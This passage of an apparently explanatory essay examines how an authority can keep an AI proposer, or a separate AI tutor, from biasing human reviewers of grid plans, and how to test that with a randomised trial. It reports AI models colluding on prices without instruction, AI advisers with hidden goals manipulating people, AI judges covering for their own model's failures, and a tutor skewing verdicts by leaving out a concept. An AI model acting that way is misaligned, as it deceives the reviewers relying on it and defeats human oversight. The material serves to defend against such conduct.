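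To prevent this, the supervisor has to gain more from an honest report than the agent can offer for silence. Suppose an approval is worth 100 points to the proposer. A tutor that gets the same reward whatever it teaches gains nothing by teaching the concept that would get the plan rejected, so even a favour worth 1 point could keep it silent. The authority would have to give the tutor more than 100 points for teaching that concept to exceed what the proposer could offer.

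A bonus for exposing weaknesses could give the tutor a stake in rejection, which is awkward because the flat fee was meant to keep the tutor from gaining from approvals. The authority could pay the bonus only for weaknesses that engineers confirm, whether or not reviewers then reject the plan. This would reward true warnings and not false ones, though it wouldn't make the tutor wholly neutral.

The proposer could bribe the tutor without money. Tirole expects most hidden rewards between people to take other forms, because money leaves evidence. Workers can avoid making trouble for a foreman who covers for them. A defence contractor can hire an official it has dealt with, and can always say that the official is talented. Similarly, the proposer could include in its plan a new data centre that would run the tutor, and give a respectable engineering reason for it.

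Such bargains are easier to enforce in a long relationship, where each side can repay the other later. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations move managers around and pay for outside consultants, even though consultants often have worse access to information. An anonymous journal referee likewise has only a one-off relationship with the author. Clearing an AI tutor's memory after every plan might not be enough, because each fresh copy has the same dispositions and a proposer trained over many rounds could learn which favours work on that model. The authority should therefore also switch to a different model from time to time.

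Tirole also argues that the threat of collusion pushes organisations towards impersonal rules. An official who must follow a rule exactly can't bend it in return for a bribe. Locking the curriculum before the plans arrive works the same way, because the tutor can then no longer offer to leave anything out.

Another remedy is to use more than one supervisor. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that dividing regulation among several regulators can help even when none is public-spirited, because each has less discretion to misuse and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. The result holds when regulators offer the firm only deals it would accept whatever its private circumstances. *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets* describes a related model by Martimort, in which duplicating self-interested regulators can also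 leave society better off.

Having every tutor teach the whole subject looks safer than dividing it among them. If one tutor teaches settling speed and another teaches spread, a proposer whose plan is weak only on spread needs to silence just the second tutor, but if every tutor teaches both, it has to silence them all. Suppose approval is worth 100 points to the proposer and each tutor would earn a 20-point bonus for exposing the weakness. The proposer would have to give each tutor at least 20 points to stay silent, so silencing five would take at least the full 100 points, and silencing six would take more than approval is worth.

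Using several tutors helps only if they make separate decisions. Suppose each tutor has a 20% chance of exposing a misleading plan. With one tutor, the plan gets through 80% of the time. With ten independent tutors, it gets through only if all ten miss it or keep quiet, which happens about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten tutors that always act alike still let it through 80% of the time. If they act alike in half of all cases and independently in the rest, it gets through about 45% of the time.

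Bonuses also won't influence a tutor that wants the plan approved for its own reasons and cares little about reward. Ten such tutors would all keep quiet even if the proposer offered them nothing.

### Whether language models coordinate unprompted

The best current evidence comes from simulated markets, where AI agents set prices but can't send each other messages. The agents all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each has an incentive to undercut the others. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an influential experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which language models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the prompt affected how far prices rose above that level. Prices also rose when the researchers inserted concerns about a price war into the agents' reasoning.

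Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined what breaks this pattern. Their starting point is a condition for two sellers to keep prices high when each responds to a detected betrayal by competing for ever after. Let *D* be a seller's profit in a round when it undercuts its rival, *C* its profit when both keep prices high, and *N* its profit under ordinary competition. Let *ρ* be the chance that the rival detects an undercut. The seller keeps its price high only if it values next round's profit, relative to this round's, by at least

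(*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*)).

With profits of 10, 6 and 2, the threshold is 0.5 if the rival always notices and 0.8 if it notices one time in four. If the rival never notices, the threshold is 1, which no seller in the model reaches. This is the logic behind Drexler's condition about repetition and visibility. A tutor that never learns what happened to a plan can't punish a proposer for breaking a bargain, so it has little reason to trust such a bargain. Parallel conduct is unaffected, because no one would gain by deviating from it.

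Keppo and colleagues then ran the market with agents based on an open DeepSeek model, repeating each arrangement ten times for up to 1,000 rounds per run. They told "patient" agents to value future profits highly. Two agents that optimized only for the current round charged roughly the competitive price.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that cares only about the current round | 10% |
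| Two agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in the models' aims and information weakened collusion, as Drexler would expect, but a difference in their size did not. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. An authority therefore shouldn't assume that a tutor won't collude with the proposer just because it is weaker.

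Much of the drop with four and five sellers comes from the choice of benchmark, so it supports large ensembles less than it seems to. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, about $1.47, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, puts it at $1.33 for four sellers in what appears to be the same market. The four agents charged $1.63 on average, which is 23% above that, about the same markup as with two sellers. For five sellers, the same calculation gives about 15%. Adding sellers still made collusion slower and less stable, and the five never settled on a common price.

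Lee's own experiment tested whether mixing models from different companies helps. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning set to the minimum. On Lee's scale, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude markets scored 79%, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets scored −15%, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers left.

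Mixing the models made little difference on average. Mixed markets scored 31% and single-model markets 40%, a gap that could easily be chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 92%, higher than either model did alone. Markets with one seller from each company scored 2%, which fits the idea that diversity works only when there are enough different models. But that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixes that Lee tested.

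Two sellers run by models from different companies are the closest match to a tutor and a proposer. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that paired models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in a market where sellers choose quantities. Pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. An instruction not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to instructions to avoid collusion. An authority might as well include such an instruction but shouldn't depend on it.

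Some of this behaviour looks more like shared habit than clever cooperation. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at $3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at $2.50, before they had seen any prices, so a copy could have predicted its partner's first move perfectly. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at $3.00, which was so far above the monopoly price that each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, so fear of punishment probably wasn't what kept prices high.

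All of these sellers had a direct stake in the price, and most could watch their rivals' moves for hundreds of rounds. A well-separated tutor would have neither advantage, and no model in these experiments had to teach anything. The experiments do show that models can act together without messages or instructions when their rewards favour it, and that using another company's model often doesn't prevent this. An authority with a limited budget should therefore first make sure that the tutor gains nothing from the verdict and never learns it. If money is left for more tutors, it would be better to buy two or three with clearly different aims and training than ten copies of the same one.

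## Testing whether the separation works

Even after taking every precaution described so far, an authority may not know whether its reviewers make better decisions. To find out, it can have the proposer teach some reviewers and a separate tutor teach others, then compare their verdicts on plans whose faults it already knows. No published trial appears to have compared the two arrangements on plan review, but several recent experiments are similar enough to help design one.

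### A trial that an authority could run

The authority assigns reviewers at random to learn from the proposer, from a separate tutor, or from nobody. They all then judge the same 13 grid plans, using the same inspection reports. The organisers know that six of the plans have a serious fault, and they have good evidence that the other seven are sound. The easiest way to get such plans is to disguise the designs of existing grids whose record in storms is known.

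The reviewers must lack the concept the trial is about. If they already know to check how far disturbances spread, all the groups will catch that fault and the authority will learn nothing about the teaching. Prior knowledge may have inflated the results of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better than the unreliable assistant they questioned. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, participants were less often right when they talked with the assistant for more than one turn. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest, which wouldn't help a reviewer who lacks the concept.

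The proposer can see the plans while it teaches, as it would in real use. The separate tutor works under whatever locks or blinding the authority intends to use, and a guessing test can check whether the blinding holds. Neither tutor gets the organisers' list of faults. *StudentBench* (2026) followed a similar rule when it compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. Its tutors saw each student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the final one.

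If the organisers add a fault to a plan after the proposer has written it, they should show the proposer the altered version before it teaches. Otherwise the proposer can't steer reviewers away from the fault, and the trial will make the combined role look safer than it is.

Everything else should be the same for each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also advises researchers to write down their hypotheses and likely failures before they collect data, and to disclose any support from a company whose AI they are evaluating. The two tutors' lessons should be the same length, and reviewers shouldn't know which AI is teaching them, because they would probably trust one described as independent more. A difference in ability is harder to remove, and if the separate tutor is a weaker model, the reviewers it teaches may do worse for that reason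 alone. The authority could add a group taught by a second copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the plans, to help show how much of any difference in results comes from ability.

Each reviewer should keep the same tutor throughout the trial. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people decide, in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Only 51 dealt with how people change as they keep using the help. If a trial gives someone help with only some cases, what they learn from it affects how they handle the others, which biases the comparison. The problem would be worse with teaching, because a reviewer can't unlearn a concept before the next plan.

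### Why approval rates are not enough

The organisers should count approvals of sound and faulty plans separately. Suppose reviewers taught by the proposer give 100 verdicts, 50 on sound plans and 50 on faulty ones. If they approve 30 of the sound plans and 20 of the faulty ones, they approve 50% of the plans and judge 60% correctly.

Now suppose that reviewers taught by the separate tutor approve only 40%. If they approve 30 sound plans and 10 faulty ones, their correct verdicts rise to 70%. But if they approve 20 of each, their correct verdicts fall to 50%, and the tutor has only made them approve fewer sound plans. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking court cases with AI help, makes this distinction by reporting both how many invalid cases people rejected and how many valid ones they accepted.

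### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose the authority wants to detect a fall in approval from 50% to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the tutors make no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Those two choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, so each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384 independent verdicts.

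Verdicts from the same person are not independent, because a strict reviewer tends to be strict about every plan. If each reviewer judges 13 plans and one reviewer's verdicts correlate at 0.1, the authority has to multiply the number of verdicts by 1 + (13 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.2. Each group then needs about 845 verdicts, which takes 65 reviewers, and the whole trial needs 195.

Approvals of faulty plans matter most, but each reviewer judges only six faulty plans. To detect a fall in their approval rate from 50% to 40%, the authority needs about 96 reviewers per group.

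The number of plans also matters. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the chance of a correct answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people. Giving every group the same plans cancels out differences in difficulty, but a tutor may still help more with some plans than with others. Suppose the difference between the tutors averages 10 points but varies from plan to plan with a standard deviation of 15. If the authority wants a conclusion about plans in general, the chance of detecting the difference drops from 80% to roughly 45%. If each reviewer judged 13 plans drawn from a pool of 52, that chance would rise to nearly 70% with the same number of people.

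A trial like this can't settle a one-off urgent decision. With only one plan to judge, each reviewer gives one verdict, so the authority would need 384 people per group. A panel of 12, with six people learning from each tutor, is far too small. Even if five people in one group approved the plan and only one in the other did, the difference would not be statistically significant.

The authority therefore has to test its tutors on other plans before the urgent one arrives, and then use the version it tested. It can still split the panel between two tutors as a warning. If one half approves the plan and the other rejects it, the reviewers can compare what they were taught, and may find that one lesson left out a concept.

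### Experiments with interested AI advisers

In several experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers gave an AI adviser a hidden goal and measured how far people followed its advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consult an AI about invented purchases or personal conflicts. In the conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to a neutral adviser and in 42.3% with one that had a hidden goal. Also giving the adviser a set of psychological tactics made no clear difference (41.5%). For purchases, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with advisers that had a hidden goal, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures).

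In the conflicts, 86.4% of people still found the manipulative adviser helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% for the neutral adviser. An authority would therefore learn little about a tutor's honesty by asking reviewers to rate the tutor.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

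| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The small drop with labels was not statistically significant. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but also harder to catch.

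An authority could use the same random marking to check that its trial works. In an extra group, the organisers would tell the tutor to favour half of the plans, chosen at random for each reviewer. They could then compare how often reviewers approved the same plan when the tutor favoured it and when it didn't, without needing to know whether the plan was sound. If even this deliberate slant had no measurable effect, finding no difference between the proposer and the separate tutor would mean very little.

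There is little good evidence that having someone read the lessons for manipulation would be an adequate test, though it would be cheaper. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards about a policy, an investment or a health product. On policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear, when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds. The cards also favoured one side, so the study doesn't compare the model with neutral information.

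Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, compared scores from existing methods of detecting manipulation with how much 1,035 people's beliefs changed after a conversation with an AI. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relation to the change, and the ninth had only a weak one. The authority therefore has to measure verdicts, regardless of how manipulative the lessons seem.

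*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested an interface that names and explains an AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Among 488 people, those who had the interface moved 78% less towards the chatbot's harmful goal than those who didn't. Explaining each tactic as it appears may work better than a general label. But the interface targets emotional pressure, such as flattery, so it would find nothing to flag in a calm, accurate lesson on settling speed.

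In these experiments, researchers told the AI what to aim for. The results therefore show what an adviser with a stake in the outcome can do, but they don't measure how often a proposer trained on approvals would do the same without being told to.

The experiment most like plan review had no such instruction. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 questions each on law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Everyone saw an answer from the language model GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of things to check, written by the same model. That group got 73% of the questions right, and the other group got 74%. Accepting all of the model's answers would have scored 75%. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing their own research.

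An authority would see this result if the proposer's help added nothing. However, no group got its list from a different model, so the experiment can't show whether separation would have helped. Experts also judged only about 40% of the suggested checks likely to be useful.

### From results to diagnosis

The table below lists four results that an authority might get from its own trial.

| Result | Likely diagnosis | Next step |
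|---|---|---|
| Different tutors produce different verdicts | The choice of tutor affects decisions, and the share of correct verdicts shows which one teaches better | Look for a concept that only one of them taught |
| The tutors produce the same verdicts, but reviewers miss the known faults | Both tutors leave out the same concept or teach it badly | Have engineers write a lesson on it and test that |
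| Approval rises without accuracy | Reviewers have become more trusting or more lenient, but no better at judging | Look again for a stake in approvals, and compare the standards each tutor taught |
| Accuracy rises only on familiar plans | Reviewers have learned the examples but not the concept | Teach with more varied examples, and don't rely on the tutor for unusual plans |

To detect the last problem, the organisers have to include plans unlike those in the lessons. If all the worked examples have large power stations, some of the test plans should have many small solar farms.

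An average can also hide that only some reviewers learned anything. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) taught people to recognise where an AI makes mistakes and then tested them on new questions. Only about half worked out where the AI went wrong, and that half improved. The authority should therefore test each reviewer on the concept before they give their verdicts. It should still count the verdicts of those who fail, since leaving them out would make a confusing tutor look good.

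If the tutors' results are close, the authority can't conclude that they are equally good. *StudentBench* set a stricter test, counting AI and human tutors as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within about 4 percentage points of zero. With 65 reviewers per group, the interval would extend about 6 points either side of the estimate, so the trial could never pass. A trial would need roughly 430 reviewers per group to have a good chance of passing.

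### What the trial could miss

If the proposer and the separate tutor both leave out how far disturbances spread, their students will approve the same plans and the comparison will show no difference. Reviewers without a tutor won't reveal the problem either, because they lack the concept too. The label-free measure of shared errors gives only a minimum, so it can't rule out a shared slant. The test will expose the omission only if the organisers include plans that they know fail because disturbances spread.

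A manipulative tutor may also look honest because its learners do well while it is teaching them. *Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2020) defines the level of manipulation as the distance between the conclusion a learner reaches with the teacher and the one the same learner would reach alone from all the data. In the paper's simulations, learners chose variables for a statistical model, and naive learners tended to include several that carried nearly the same information. A manipulative teacher could get a good result by never showing them the duplicates. On new data without a teacher, naive learners made an average of 12.34 errors, compared with 2.18 for learners who understood the problem with duplicates.

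This is a good reason to test reviewers on new plans, with all the evidence and no tutor present. But Çelikok and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee catching a teacher who partially educates learners and adjusts the target to seem non-manipulative. In the grid case, the tutor could teach settling speed thoroughly and hide none of the readings. Reviewers working alone would then reach the same verdict as they did with the tutor, so the measured manipulation would be zero.

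Existing tests of AI tutors don't cover this kind of omission. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, using 11 categories of harm divided into 48 specific risks. Most of these concern damage to learning, such as giving away answers or reinforcing a misconception. The average rate of pedagogical harm, one of the categories, rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer conversations, so an authority should test its tutor over whole lessons. The benchmark includes one-sided claims among its risks, but it doesn't test whether a tutor with a stake in a later decision changes its lessons to influence that decision. A tutor that explained settling speed patiently but never mentioned spread could score well on it.

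Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents doing office work, AI judges caught 82% of the attempts that failed at least four checks but only 32% of those that failed one. Their detection rate was also 24 to 33 percentage points lower for failures by their own model than for failures by other models. The authority therefore shouldn't let a copy of the proposer certify which plans are sound.

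In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI models compared two designs for an experiment that differed by a single planted flaw, and often missed it. The paper calls even these results optimistic, because real proposals can have several interacting weaknesses, and nobody has a clean version to compare them with. Both studies used AI judges, so people may do better or worse. The organisers can at least vary the faults they plant. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal content, used AI advice that was plausible but wrong, too broad, or beside the point. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with marked errors, could provide material for a pilot.

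The main problem, which more variety doesn't solve, is that organisers can plant only faults they understand. The separate tutor was probably trained on text about those faults too, so it may teach them well and still have no information about the one that matters in a new plan.

The organisers could imitate that situation by inventing a concept. They could build a simulated grid in which disturbances travel by a made-up rule, and train only the proposer on thousands of simulated storms. The reviewers and the separate tutor would then face a plan that depends on something neither has encountered, while the organisers would still know the right verdict. An invented rule might be easier or harder to teach than a real one, but the authority would at least see whether its reviewers reject a plan they can't judge or approve it because their tutor has raised no objection.
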